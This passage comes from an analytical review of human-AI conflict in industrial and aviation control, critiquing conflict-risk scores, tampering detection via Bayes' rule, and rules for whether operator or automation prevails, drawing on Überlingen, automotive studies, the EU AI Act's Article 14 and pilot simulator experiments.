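The severity changes with α because it depends on d₀, the distance at which the probability is one half. Up to d₀, severity is d/d₀. Beyond it, the formula is

S = e^((d − d₀)^(1/n))

The published severity of 2.46 fits n = 100, so this is a hundredth root (own calculation). A root this high shrinks nearly all differences. If the distance grew about 16,000-fold, from 0.000023 to the maximum of 0.36, severity would rise only from 2.46 to 2.69. The risk score passes half its maximum before the distance reaches a hundred-thousandth of its own maximum, so in practice almost any disagreement produces a high score.

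The input distance of 0.000023 is also a problem, since it seems to come from the software's number format. But even if the distance were sound, the choice of α would decide the result.

### What the scores are good for

The observation score can rank moments within one run. It always rises with the size of the gap, so a higher score at 2,080 seconds than at 2,060 means the readings have moved further apart. A trend line on this scale might help an operator watching several variables in different units. However, the gap divided by σ gives the same ranking, is easier to explain, and still distinguishes between large gaps. Wen's score has already reached 0.99 at a gap of 10 cm and is barely higher at 30 cm (own calculation).

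Risk scores can't be compared across different kinds of conflict because their scales differ. The maximum risk is 1 for differing readings, about 2.7 for differing interpretations in the worked example, and 529 for differing actions in Wen's reactor simulation, where severity is a squared temperature difference. A risk of 3.3 would be impossible on the first two scales but is under 1 per cent of the maximum on the third.

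Wen acknowledges many of the method's limits. In the thesis, Wen calls the models "illustrative" and recommends empirical studies in several industries. Wen also considers measuring the distance between interpretations the hardest part of the work, and says that real plants need methods for many variables at once. The study of cyberattacks treats each type of attack separately, although real attacks often combine several, and tests them on a single well-known reactor model. These warnings are fair, but they mostly concern how far the method extends. The severity formula leaves out consequences, which is a problem even for one variable in one tank.

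In *A risk-based model for human-artificial intelligence conflict resolution in process systems*, Wen and Khan (2024) propose another mathematical model, again applied to the two-phase separator, that links conflict risk to strategies for resolving the conflict.

### Does a high score mean tampering?

Wen also uses the scores to decide whether a conflict comes from a fault or from tampering, where someone has deliberately introduced false readings or commands. *Distinguishing Attacks and Failures in Industrial Control Systems*, a thesis on floodgates, also points out that the two need different remedies.

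The rule comes from a simulation of a stirred chemical reactor. A *model predictive controller*, which chooses its actions by forecasting their effects, sets the coolant temperature. The normal value is 299 kelvin, and the controller can raise or lower it by up to 23 kelvin. Wen bases the probability of conflict on the deviation from 299 kelvin as a fraction of the 23 kelvin allowed, and uses the square of the deviation as the severity. The maximum risk is therefore 23², or 529.

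Wen's rule is to treat a conflict as a fault while the probability is below 0.5 and the risk is below half its maximum, and as tampering above those values. In the run used for the calculation, false commands begin at 200 seconds. The results are:

| Time | Deviation of coolant (own calculation) | Probability | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 257 s | 2.6 K | 0.50 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 300 s | 5.5 K | 0.62 | 30.7 | 19.1 |
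| 400 s | 13.5 K | 0.84 | 181.1 | 151.4 |
| 458 s | 17.0 K | 0.92 | 287.8 | 264.5 |
| 500 s | 20.9 K | 0.97 | 438.6 | 425.0 |

The probability reaches its threshold at 257 seconds and the risk reaches its own at 458. For the 201 seconds in between, the two halves of the rule contradict each other. Wen considers it relatively aggressive to disconnect the network at the earlier time and more reasonable to do so at the later one. But the product concentration starts to fall at 430 seconds, so waiting for the risk threshold means acting after the process has been disturbed.

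Wen bases the rule on the assumption that every conflict comes from either tampering or a fault, so their probabilities add up to one. Wen then uses the conflict score as the probability of tampering, but gives no reason why a large deviation should make tampering the more likely cause. The two-cause assumption also leaves out conflicts with neither cause, such as when an operator makes room for a slug of liquid.

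The simulation can't supply the missing argument, because every reactor run involves tampering and none involves a fault. It shows that the score rises during tampering, but to distinguish tampering from faults, the score must also stay low during faults. Wen's separator runs suggest that it wouldn't. The formula for readings puts risk above one half once the gap exceeds about 3.6 cm, so the rule would classify the harmless 15 cm gap caused by sand as tampering (own calculation).

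Another pair of runs shows the problem more clearly. In the study of interpretation conflict, Wen simulates a faulty sensor whose readings range from 0.2 to 0.9 m and cluster around 0.7 m. This fault and a logic error in the controller together produce the risk of 1.52 at 2,001 seconds. In a later study, the same pattern of readings represents tampering and again scores about 1.52. Because this exceeds half the maximum, 1.34, Wen concludes that the cause is not a fault. The same comparison would misidentify the sensor fault and logic error in the earlier study as tampering.

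Ordinary operations can also trigger the rule. If managers order a product with a concentration of 2.5 instead of 2 kilomoles per cubic metre, the controller settles the coolant at 290.2 kelvin, 8.8 below normal. From the published figures, the probability would be above 0.62, so this half of the rule would wrongly indicate tampering. If an intruder makes the same change, the risk is at most about 65 out of 529, so the other half would wrongly indicate a fault (own calculation).

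### Why rare causes need strong evidence

Even a score that did respond more to tampering than to faults could mislead if tampering is rare. The calculation uses *Bayes' rule*, which combines how common a cause is with how well the evidence fits it. Suppose that 1 conflict in 1,000 comes from tampering, and that the score exceeds the threshold in 90 per cent of those cases but only 20 per cent of the others (illustrative figures). In 100,000 conflicts we would get:

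| Cause | Conflicts | Score above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 100 | 90 |
| Anything else | 99,900 | 19,980 |
| Total | 100,000 | 20,070 |

Of the 20,070 conflicts with a high score, 90 (about 0.4 per cent) come from tampering. A high score is evidence of tampering, since it makes tampering roughly four and a half times as likely as before. But a team that disconnected the network after every high score would be wrong in 222 cases out of 223 (own calculation).

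Computer security has long dealt with this problem. Axelsson (1999) argues in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the rate of false alarms is what limits an intrusion detection system. With the figures above, only 0.5 per cent of high scores would come from tampering, even if every case of tampering scored high. For at least half of high scores to come from tampering, the plant would have to reduce false alarms from 20 per cent of other conflicts to about 0.09 per cent, or tampering would have to cause more than 18 per cent of conflicts (own calculation). The second condition might hold during a known attack on similar plants, and the threshold could then reasonably be lower.

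Ignoring the signal isn't a solution either. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* makes this point about detection systems in general, and proposes policies based on waiting times as a compromise between acting on every signal and ignoring them all.

The best remedy is probably more evidence of a different kind. *Bayesian network model to distinguish between intentional attacks and accidental technical failures* describes a model for floodgates in which background factors and test results each raise the likelihood of either an attack on the sensor or a sensor failure. For the separator, useful evidence might include recent maintenance, whether anyone authorised a change of settings, and whether an independent gauge's reading matches the transmitter's.

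Whether a repair works is also evidence about the cause. In the integrated study, Wen suggests trying to resolve a fault first and considering an attack if that fails, which is better advice than the threshold. Suppose a repair ends 95 per cent of the conflicts with other causes but only 5 per cent of those due to tampering. If a high-scoring conflict continues after the repair, the chance of tampering rises from 0.4 to about 8 per cent (own calculation, illustrative figures). That may well justify calling in a security specialist, but not yet disconnecting the network, which Wen warns in the same study is itself an incident. Where a false command could cause serious harm within minutes, the plant should bring the process to a safe state without waiting to establish the cause.

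### Counting disagreements and who turns out to be right

A risk estimate needs events that people can count and consequences that they can value. For conflict, this comes down to four questions:

- How often do the human and the AI disagree?
- When they do, who is right?
- Whose choice takes effect?
- What does a wrong outcome cost?

Suppose an operator and an AI both judge 10,000 decisions about the separator valve in a year, and disagree on 200 of them. Later checks show that the AI was right in 120 of these, the operator in 60 and neither in 20. The operator's choice prevails in 75 per cent of disagreements, whoever is right (illustrative figures). The outcomes are then:

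| Who was right | Disagreements | Operator prevails | AI prevails | Wrong outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 120 | 90 | 30 | 90 |
| Operator | 60 | 45 | 15 | 15 |
| Neither | 20 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 200 | 150 | 50 | 125 |

So 125 of the 200 disagreements end with the wrong action. In 90 of those 125, the operator overruled the AI when it was right.

The calculation must also include the 9,800 decisions on which both parties agreed. If 0.5 per cent of those were wrong, they would add 49 wrong outcomes, more than a quarter of the new total of 174.

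The estimate assumes that the operator prevails equally often whoever is right. If operators yield more readily when they are mistaken, there would be fewer wrong outcomes even though operators still prevail 75 per cent of the time overall. To check the assumption, the plant needs to record who prevailed separately for each row of the table.

A risk estimate also needs a consistent way to count conflicts. Sampling once a second would log the 440-second dispute in the third separator episode as 440 conflicts, although it is one disagreement over one decision. Counting episodes instead of samples avoids giving long disputes more weight than short ones.

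Some disputes are not resolved in time, as in the third episode, where the valve breaks before either party prevails. In the example above, 75 disagreements end with the right action, but if 4 of those actions came too late, there would be 129 wrong outcomes instead of 125. A plant with fast processes should record late cases separately, because faster handover could prevent them even if nobody's judgement improved.

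### From wrong outcomes to losses

Wrong outcomes differ in cost. Overruling a correct AI may just waste some oil, while an AI that prevails with a false reading could overfill the tank. The average losses below are illustrative and include the many cases in which nothing happens:

| Wrong outcome | Number | Average loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator overrules an AI that is right | 90 | $200 | $18,000 |
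| AI prevails over an operator who is right | 15 | $4,000 | $60,000 |
| They disagree and neither is right | 20 | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| They agree and both are wrong | 49 | $3,000 | $147,000 |
| Total | 174 | | $245,000 |

The 90 cases in which the operator wrongly prevails are the largest group of errors but cause the least loss. The 15 in which the AI wrongly prevails cause more than three times as much in total. Errors on which the operator and the AI agree account for 60 per cent of the loss, because nobody is in a position to notice them early. This ranking would change if the loss per error were different, and Wen's severity formula leaves that loss out.

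An average can hide rare disasters, so it is better to estimate how often accidents such as an overflow would happen. Suppose one wrong outcome in ten would overfill the tank if nothing intervened, and an automatic high-level trip fails one time in a hundred. The 125 wrong outcomes from disagreements would then cause 125 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.125 overflows a year, or one every eight years. Adding the 49 agreed errors raises this to 0.174 a year, or about one every six years (own calculation, illustrative figures). These figures hold only if the trip and the controller don't share a transmitter.

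This approach needs data that few plants are likely to have. Disagreements are fairly easy to log, but someone has to decide afterwards who was right. A later level reading may settle it. In other cases, both actions would have been acceptable, or nobody can tell what would have happened if the other action had been taken. Recording these cases as right or wrong would make the estimate look more precise than it is, so they should have their own row in the table.

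Small counts also make the estimate uncertain. The 15 cases in which the AI wrongly prevailed could easily have been 9 or 24 in another year with the same underlying risk, and at $4,000 each, the loss would range from $36,000 to $96,000. Errors on which the operator and the AI agree are harder to estimate because they don't appear in any log of disputes, so the plant has to check a random sample of agreements against an independent measurement. If it checked 600 and found 3 wrong, the estimated error rate would be 0.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.1 to 1.5 per cent. Among 9,800 agreements, that is between 10 and just over 140 errors (own calculation). The risk estimate should include these ranges along with the total.

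The measured gap can still help estimate risk once there are outcomes to compare it with. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant records the largest gap in each of its 200 disagreements. The high-level trip stopped the inflow in 3 of the 150 disagreements where the gap stayed below 5 cm, and in 9 of the 50 where it was larger. The estimated chance of needing the trip is therefore 2 per cent for small gaps and 18 per cent for large ones. With only 50 cases, the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 31 per cent, but it is the probability of a definite event, so the plant can check it against next year's records.

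## Deciding who prevails and how a conflict ends

When the operator and the controller command different valve positions, the valve can take only one. A rule of authority, set in advance, determines whose command it follows. Designers have five main options: human priority, AI priority, priority that depends on the situation, a blend of both commands, and a safe stop.

### Five ways to settle a dispute

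Under *human priority*, the person's command takes effect whenever the two disagree. The operator may know something the controller has no input for, such as the expected slug of liquid, and is usually accountable for the outcome. The highway assist system that Monkhouse analysed works this way, since the driver can cancel it by steering. The rule fails if the person is mistaken, reacts too late or doesn't realise there is anything to overrule.

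Under *AI priority*, the system's decision overrides the human's. Anti-lock brakes release and reapply the brakes many times a second, however hard the driver presses the pedal. No driver could do this as quickly, and the task is narrow enough for engineers to test thoroughly. But the driver can't correct the system when its assumptions don't hold. On loose gravel, for example, locked wheels can stop a car in a shorter distance than anti-lock brakes.

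With *conditional priority*, authority depends on the time left or the state of the process. For example, the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft by radio. The US Federal Aviation Administration's accident study *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* gives its warning times above 20,000 feet. When two aircraft are 48 seconds from their closest approach, TCAS issues a traffic advisory, and the crew should look for the other aircraft without manoeuvring. At 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory to climb or descend, which the crew should follow at once, without asking the air traffic controller. Conditional priority suits emergencies that leave no time for discussion. It fails if the parties don't know that priority has changed, or if they have learned different rules.

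*Blending* combines the two commands. Some driver-assistance systems add their own steering force to the driver's, so each can correct the other's small errors and the driver can feel what the automation is doing. But a compromise between two good actions can be a bad one. If the driver steers left around an obstacle and the system steers right with equal force, the car goes straight into it.

In a *safe stop*, neither party prevails and the process goes to a harmless state. A high-level trip on a separator closes the inlet whatever the operator and the controller command, so nobody has to decide which is right. The switch at Buncefield should have done this for the petrol tank, but it was inoperable. Some processes have no safe stop. An aircraft can't halt in mid-air, and closing a separator's inlet may raise the pressure upstream. Stops also reduce production, which tempts staff to disable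 a trip that operates too often.

### Überlingen: two instructions and two rules

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying west and a Boeing 757 cargo jet flying north were both at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The only controller on duty in Zurich was responsible for both, and he also had to guide a late arrival from a second screen ten feet away. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone system. A controller in Karlsruhe got an alert on his display and tried three times to call Zurich, but couldn't get through.

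The FAA timeline gives this sequence:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory in both cockpits |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
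| 13 | The Boeing crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller is busy at the other screen |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The crew had full control of the aircraft and could have followed either instruction, but their documents favoured the controller's. The Tupolev's operations manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional instrument. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow it even against a controller's instructions. The Boeing operator's manual gave TCAS clear priority. Investigators concluded that each crew had followed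 the procedures it was trained in.

The collision happened because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Either rule would probably have prevented it if both crews had used the same one. If both crews had put TCAS first, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. If both had put the controller first, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet, because he had not told it to descend, and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it (own calculation, assuming the same descent).

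There are still good reasons to put TCAS first. The two TCAS units coordinate their advice, whereas the controller didn't know what either unit had advised. He also told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, ahead and to the right, but it was coming from the left. The investigators argued that a resolution advisory should have the highest priority because TCAS issues one only when other means of separation have proved insufficient or wrong. Checking the advisory with the controller could use up the time left for avoiding a collision.

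MiGFlug's *Überlingen* dates the change in international rules to November 2003, when the International Civil Aviation Organization gave TCAS resolution advisories precedence over a controller's instructions. The new rule applies to the last 35 seconds or so before a possible collision, when a person has little time to work out why the two instructions differ. It doesn't imply that TCAS is generally better than a controller at assessing traffic.

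### When a machine should take over

Researchers who favour human-centred automation have often held that the human must have final authority. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* that whether the human should have it depends on the context. A person may misread the situation, or read it correctly but have too little time to act. They ask whether a machine that detects either problem should only warn the person or take over temporarily.

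Their first case is a driver who doesn't brake when the car ahead slows sharply. Suppose the computer recognises the danger with probability *s*, recognises that the driver isn't braking with probability *n*, and the driver reacts to a warning in time with probability *r*. If the computer's two judgements fail independently, the chances of preventing the accident are:

warning: s × n × r

automatic braking: s × n

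Since *r* can't exceed one, automatic braking prevents at least as many accidents as a warning. With illustrative values of 0.95 for *s*, 0.99 for *n* and 0.70 for *r*, the warning works 66 per cent of the time and the brakes work 94 per cent of the time (own calculation).

The drawback of automatic braking is that the computer may brake on a clear road, which could cause a rear-end collision. It could reduce such errors by waiting for more information. Waiting leaves a driver less time to respond to a warning, but it affects automatic braking less. Probably the best argument for machine authority is that the computer may be able to confirm a danger only once it is too late for a warning to help.

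Inagaki and Sheridan compare the probabilities without weighing the harm of each error or counting how often dangerous moments occur. Suppose the driver fails to brake in 100 dangerous moments and rightly doesn't brake in a million safe ones. If the computer mistakes 1 safe moment in 10,000 for a dangerous one, automatic braking prevents 28 more accidents than warnings do, but causes 99 false brakings. It is worth having if the average false braking does less than about 28 per cent of the harm of an accident. If the computer mistakes 1 safe moment in 100, that limit drops to about 0.3 per cent (own calculation, illustrative figures, treating a false warning as harmless).

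In the second case, a driver is about to change lanes and hasn't noticed a faster car coming up from behind. Besides giving a warning, the computer has two ways to intervene. *Hard protection* ignores the driver's steering for a while. *Soft protection* makes the wheel stiffer, but the driver can still turn it with more force. Hard protection prevents the most accidents. But if the computer is wrong and the lane is free, hard protection blocks a safe lane change, which soft protection still allows.

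A planned lane change is also harder for the computer to recognize than braking. A sensor can detect that the driver is pressing the brake, but the computer has to infer a planned lane change from signs such as more frequent glances at the side mirror.

Inagaki and Sheridan also describe earlier simulator experiments in which the computer made no errors. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but were less willing to accept hard protection against a lane change, although it prevented more accidents than a warning. The researchers suggest that people more readily accept a machine that does what they failed to do than one that stops them from doing what they want. They propose combining the two kinds of authority, so that the machine can take over and the driver can take control back.

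### The human-centred reply

Traffic law supports one objection to taking control away from the driver. Inagaki and Sheridan note that the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. If a driver is responsible for what the car does, taking away control seems unfair as well as risky. They reply that it may be equally unwise to blame a driver for an accident that nobody could have prevented in the time available.

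A second objection is that machines lack judgement. Wen considers automated systems more reliable than people but unable to make value judgements or to correct the consequences of their own failures. The objection is strong in the case of the separator when a slug is coming, because the right level depends on information the controller doesn't have. It is weaker when a car ahead is braking hard, since everyone agrees that hitting it would be bad.

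The strongest objection seems to be that a computer's accuracy over a whole journey is a poor guide to its accuracy when it overrules the driver. A driver who isn't braking may be distracted, but may also have seen that the road is clear. In the example above, the computer judges 9,999 out of 10,000 safe moments correctly, yet it would brake correctly 94 times and wrongly 99 times, so more than half of its interventions would be mistakes (own calculation).

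Harel, in *AI Challenges in Emergency Control Design*, takes a middle position. He thinks people should normally supervise, and that automation should override them only if preventing an accident requires immediate action. His example is Auto-GCAS, a ground-collision avoidance system for fighter aircraft, which can pull the aircraft up when the pilot has lost consciousness from high acceleration.

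Both sides would accept a machine that acts when the person can't, and both have reason to worry about one that often acts wrongly. They disagree mainly about what should happen when a conscious person has time to act but refuses. In that case, human priority or soft protection seems the better default unless records show that the machine is nearly always right in such disputes, or that its mistakes do much less harm than the person's.

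### Choosing a response by risk

Wen and Khan address conflicts over observation, interpretation and action with their risk-based resolution model for process systems. Letting the response depend on risk makes sense, because a dispute over a few litres of oil doesn't justify a shutdown. But while a risk estimate can show how urgently someone must act, it can't settle who should prevail. If the transmitter reads 10 cm higher than the gauge, the gap is the same whichever instrument is wrong, and the danger may be just as great. Choosing between the operator and the controller therefore takes evidence about which of them is right.

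This matters especially for any rule based on the risk scores in Wen's thesis. Those scores leave out the consequences, so the rule could trigger a drastic response to a harmless difference.

In the thesis, Wen recommends that the operator should clearly have higher priority than the AI once a sensor fault is confirmed, and should then be able to switch to manual and have simple instructions for resolving the conflict. This would help when the fault is easy to find. In the third separator episode, however, the operator checks the equipment and finds nothing wrong, although the transmitter is drifting. The condition for human priority is therefore never met, and the operator and the AI keep counteracting each other's control of the valve until it breaks.

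A plant could instead use the length of the dispute as the trigger, for example with a trip that closes the inlet if the readings differ by more than 4 cm for a full minute. In the third episode, this would happen at about 2,120 seconds, more than six minutes before the valve fails. The trip would also stop the plant at about 640 seconds in the first episode, although the level was normal and the operator was going to clean the transmitter (own calculation). Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of a stop compared with those of an overflow.

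### Who is right when they disagree

In the example of 200 disagreements, the AI was right in 120, the operator in 60 and neither in 20. The operator prevailed in 75 per cent of cases, regardless of who was right, and 125 ended with the wrong action. If the AI had prevailed in 75 per cent instead, 95 would have ended with the wrong action. These include 30 cases in which the operator wrongly prevails, 45 in which the AI does, and 20 in which neither is right.

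An operator who can often tell when the AI is right does better still. Suppose the operator yields in 70 per cent of the cases where the AI is right and holds firm in 80 per cent of the cases where the operator is right. The operator then wrongly overrules the AI in 36 cases and wrongly yields in 12. Adding the same 20 cases in which neither is right gives 68 wrong decisions in total.

The picture changes once the errors have a cost. The earlier example put the average loss at $200 when the operator overrules an AI that is right, $4,000 when the AI prevails over an operator who is right, and $1,000 when neither is right. The results are (own calculation, illustrative figures):

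| Rule | Wrong outcomes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The operator always prevails | 140 | $44,000 |
| The operator prevails in 75% of cases, whoever is right | 125 | $98,000 |
| The AI prevails in 75% of cases, whoever is right | 95 | $206,000 |
| The AI always prevails | 80 | $260,000 |
| The operator yields in 70% of cases where the AI is right and holds in 80% where the operator is right | 68 | $75,200 |

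Among the first four rules, those with fewer errors cause more loss. Always following the AI gives 60 fewer wrong outcomes than always following the operator, but nearly six times the loss. When the two disagree, the AI is right twice as often as the operator. It would have to be right more than 20 times as often to justify giving it fixed priority here, because each of its mistakes causes 20 times as much loss.

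Overall accuracy would be a poor guide to who should prevail. Over 10,000 decisions, the AI is right 98.7 per cent of the time and the operator 98.1 per cent. When both judge the same decisions, the party with the higher overall accuracy must also be right more often in disagreements, because the decisions they agree on count equally for both. But the difference of 0.6 percentage points does not show the two-to-one ratio in disputes or how serious the errors are. The comparison can also favour the wrong party if a supplier tested the AI on easier cases than the operator faces.

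A single ratio for all disputes can also hide where each party does well. Suppose 150 of the disagreements happen in ordinary running, with the AI right in 110, the operator in 25 and neither in 15. The other 50 happen when a slug is due or someone has just serviced a sensor, with the AI right in 10, the operator in 35 and neither in 5. Suppose also that wrongly following the AI costs $500 in ordinary running and $6,500 in the unusual cases, which keeps the average at $4,000. If the AI prevails in ordinary running and the operator prevails otherwise, there are 55 wrong outcomes and the loss is $34,500 (own calculation, illustrative figures). Both figures are lower than those for any rule in the table.

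Stopping the process at every disagreement would be cheaper than this conditional rule only if each stop cost less than about $170 and always prevented the loss.

These comparisons assume that people behave the same under every rule, which is doubtful. If the AI always prevails in ordinary running, operators have less reason to look at the sight gauge, and some errors they would have disputed become agreed errors. In the example, the conditional rule saves $9,500 compared with always following the operator. Since an agreed error costs $3,000 on average, four extra ones would cancel the saving. A plant that changes its rule of authority should therefore keep checking a sample of the decisions where the operator and the AI agree.

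### What an override needs

An operator who has formal priority also needs a practical way to use it. For an override to work, the operator must have time to notice the problem, check it, decide, operate the control and wait for the process to respond. Designers should measure how long these steps take, because people may be slower than expected even when they do the right thing. The designers of TCAS expected crews to reach a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds. The Boeing crew at Überlingen responded in the standard way and took about 12 seconds.

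Everyone who may need the override should be able to apply the *force* it requires for as long as the dispute lasts. A driver can push harder on a stiff steering wheel for a second or two, but holding a heavy control for minutes is much harder. In a control room, the number of steps matters in the same way as force. A password and two confirmation boxes prevent accidental overrides, but they take time and attention in an emergency.

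*Visibility* means that everyone affected can tell who has control. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a driver who isn't trying to change lanes may never notice an unnecessary protective intervention if it comes without an alert. This avoids annoying the driver, but the driver may then first discover the protection when the wheel resists. A quiet, permanent indicator would probably be better than either an alarm or silence. Other people may need the information too. At Überlingen, the Boeing crew reported its TCAS descent 23 seconds after the advisory, and the controller missed the message. An automatic signal on his screen might have stopped him from repeating his instruction, but only if he had been looking at it.

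The operator also needs confirmation that a command has taken effect, not just that the system has received it. In the third separator episode, the valve ends up stuck fully open, and a screen that showed only the commanded position would falsely reassure the operator. The display should show the measured valve position and whether the level is responding. If the valve doesn't move, the operator needs another way to stop the inflow.

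Finally, the override should last until the operator ends it. The 737 MAX crews could counter each automatic trim input, but MCAS could start again five seconds later. On the separator, the controller should also stop accumulating error while the operator has control, a feature called *anti-windup*. Otherwise, it may move the valve sharply when the operator hands back control.

Handing control back to the automation too early can restart the conflict, as happened on the earlier Lion Air flight when the captain switched the electric trim back on. The operator should first correct the reading, goal or setting that started the conflict. If the cause is still unknown, the controller should stay disconnected or run with narrow limits on how far it can move the valve.

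### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will turn some of these design choices into duties. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

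- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure

The last two items resemble human priority and a safe stop. They probably don't rule out every system that acts before a person can respond, because the duty covers only what is appropriate and proportionate. Article 14 sets no limit on how long an override may take or how much force it may need. A provider could therefore offer a working stop button that no operator could reach in time, but would then have to argue that oversight is still effective.

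It isn't always clear which systems the duties cover. Johnsen and Aminoff (2024), in *Use of ANSI/HFES Human Readiness Level to Ensure Safety in Automation*, think that AI in the oil and gas industry's process control, drilling and automatic safety systems might count as high-risk. They add that questions about responsibility, competence, resources and authority in human oversight remain open. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to most AI in cars and aircraft, which have their own safety legislation.

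The duties don't apply yet because an amending law postponed the high-risk requirements, which include Article 14, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as critical infrastructure. They will apply from 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027, to AI in products covered by the EU legislation in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. The delay gives the standards committee time to publish technical standards, and providers who follow them will be presumed to comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready.

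Organisations that use high-risk systems have duties too. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that they must ensure the people overseeing these systems are competent.

Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, calls this a loophole and warns that it gives companies a reason to bring risky systems to market early (Soares, 2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). The exemption could last a long time in process plants, where equipment often stays in service for decades. A level controller that came under the Act and went on sale in 2027 might never have to meet Article 14, even if an operator had no practical way to overrule it.

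## Testing the assessment with people

An estimate of conflict risk depends on how often operators yield to the AI, how often they hold firm and how long they take. The process-safety studies can't supply these figures because no operator took part. Wen's simulations replace the person with a simple formula or an undisturbed copy of the automatic controller.

Wen leaves human error out of the study of sensor faults because it is hard to predict and quantify, but the study of interpretation conflict includes two human mistakes. The simulated operator reads the level as 20 cm lower than it is for ten seconds, and later responds five times as strongly as usual because of a misunderstanding.

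A formula like this does not represent an operator who looks away, hesitates or gives in. In the third separator episode, the simulated operator opposes the controller for 440 seconds, until the valve breaks. A real operator might cut out the controller after one minute or accept its reading after two. Only trials with people can show which response is more common.

### A model of what the pilot has missed

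Pizziol and colleagues came closer to testing an assessment. They used a model of an autopilot to predict the situations in which conflicts would occur, and then put pilots in those situations.

Their model is a *Petri net*, a diagram made of places, transitions and tokens. A place stands for a possible state, such as "level off" or "climb", and a token marks the current state. A transition is a change of state. It can fire only if every place that leads into it has a token, and firing moves the tokens to the next places.

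The net has one set of places for the autopilot's actual mode and another for the mode the pilot believes is active. When the pilot selects a climb, the transition takes a token from both "level off" places and puts one in both "climb" places. If the aircraft is levelling off close to its maximum speed and the autopilot starts to climb by itself to slow down, only the autopilot's token moves. The pilot's token stays in "level off", so the pilot's climb command lacks one of the two tokens it needs and becomes a *dead* transition, meaning one that can no longer fire.

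Someone reading the diagram sees the conflict as a mismatch between the two tokens. The analysis looks for the dead transition instead, because looking for mismatches would require listing every inconsistent combination in advance. Ten possible modes would already give 90 combinations (own calculation). A dead transition is a warning that the pilot would be giving commands from a wrong starting point, although the pilot can still turn the knob in the cockpit.

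A pilot can be unaware of an automatic change because the cockpit does not signal it or because the pilot misses the signal. The model treats both cases alike. It also covers cases where the autopilot quietly cancels a command the pilot has just given, or where a single command changes two things and the pilot knows about only one. A command would be cancelled in this way on the separator if the operator switched the controller to manual and a restart returned it to automatic (own example).

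The model assumes that pilots know how the autopilot works and will draw the right conclusion from any notice they perceive. It therefore accounts for pilots missing information, but not for pilots misunderstanding it.

### Ten pilots and three automatic changes

Pizziol and colleagues designed an autopilot based on several real ones. They analysed it and found three automatic changes that were certain to leave a dead transition, and they built all three into a 15-minute simulator flight.

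The pilots, who had between 55 and 12,000 flight hours, were well prepared. They knew the purpose of the experiment, sat through a 20-minute tutorial and trained for an hour. During training they had to explain the autopilot's logic and recover from all three situations. The results were:

| | Climbs instead of levelling off | Switches itself off | Levels off instead of descending |
|---|---|---|---|
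| Cause | Speed close to the maximum | Brief overspeed in a jet stream | Speed close to the maximum, with a lower altitude selected |
| Pilots who faced it | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Noticed it in flight | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Took a relevant action | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Resolved it | 1 | 7 | 1 |

In the unwanted climb, eight pilots flew too close to another aircraft and said afterwards that they had noticed nothing, though the experimenters recorded one of them as having noticed. The pilots explained that they had been busy programming the autopilot with a series of instructions from air traffic control.

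All ten participants noticed when the autopilot switched itself off, although the overspeed alarm had suppressed the disconnection alarm. They were watching the altimeter because the aircraft was about to reach its assigned altitude of 11,000 feet, and they saw it keep climbing past that. The remedy was to press the autopilot button. The seven who resolved the conflict took between 3 and 26 seconds to take their first relevant action. Of the three who failed, one took 37 seconds, by which time an aircraft climbing steadily would have passed the limit of 11,500 feet (own calculation). The other two acted within 6 and 9 seconds and still failed, so a fast response does not prove that an operator has understood the problem.

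In the interrupted descent, eight of nine pilots noticed that something was wrong, but only one resolved it. Only one pilot said he had understood the autopilot's behaviour, and the rest reported that it had failed. The autopilot was following its rules, as the unmanned helicopter Ressac was when its operators made the same mistake. The model leaves out this kind of misunderstanding, so Pizziol and colleagues propose adding a place to the net for a notice that the pilot perceives but misinterprets. They also suggest that the display could explain why the aircraft has levelled off.

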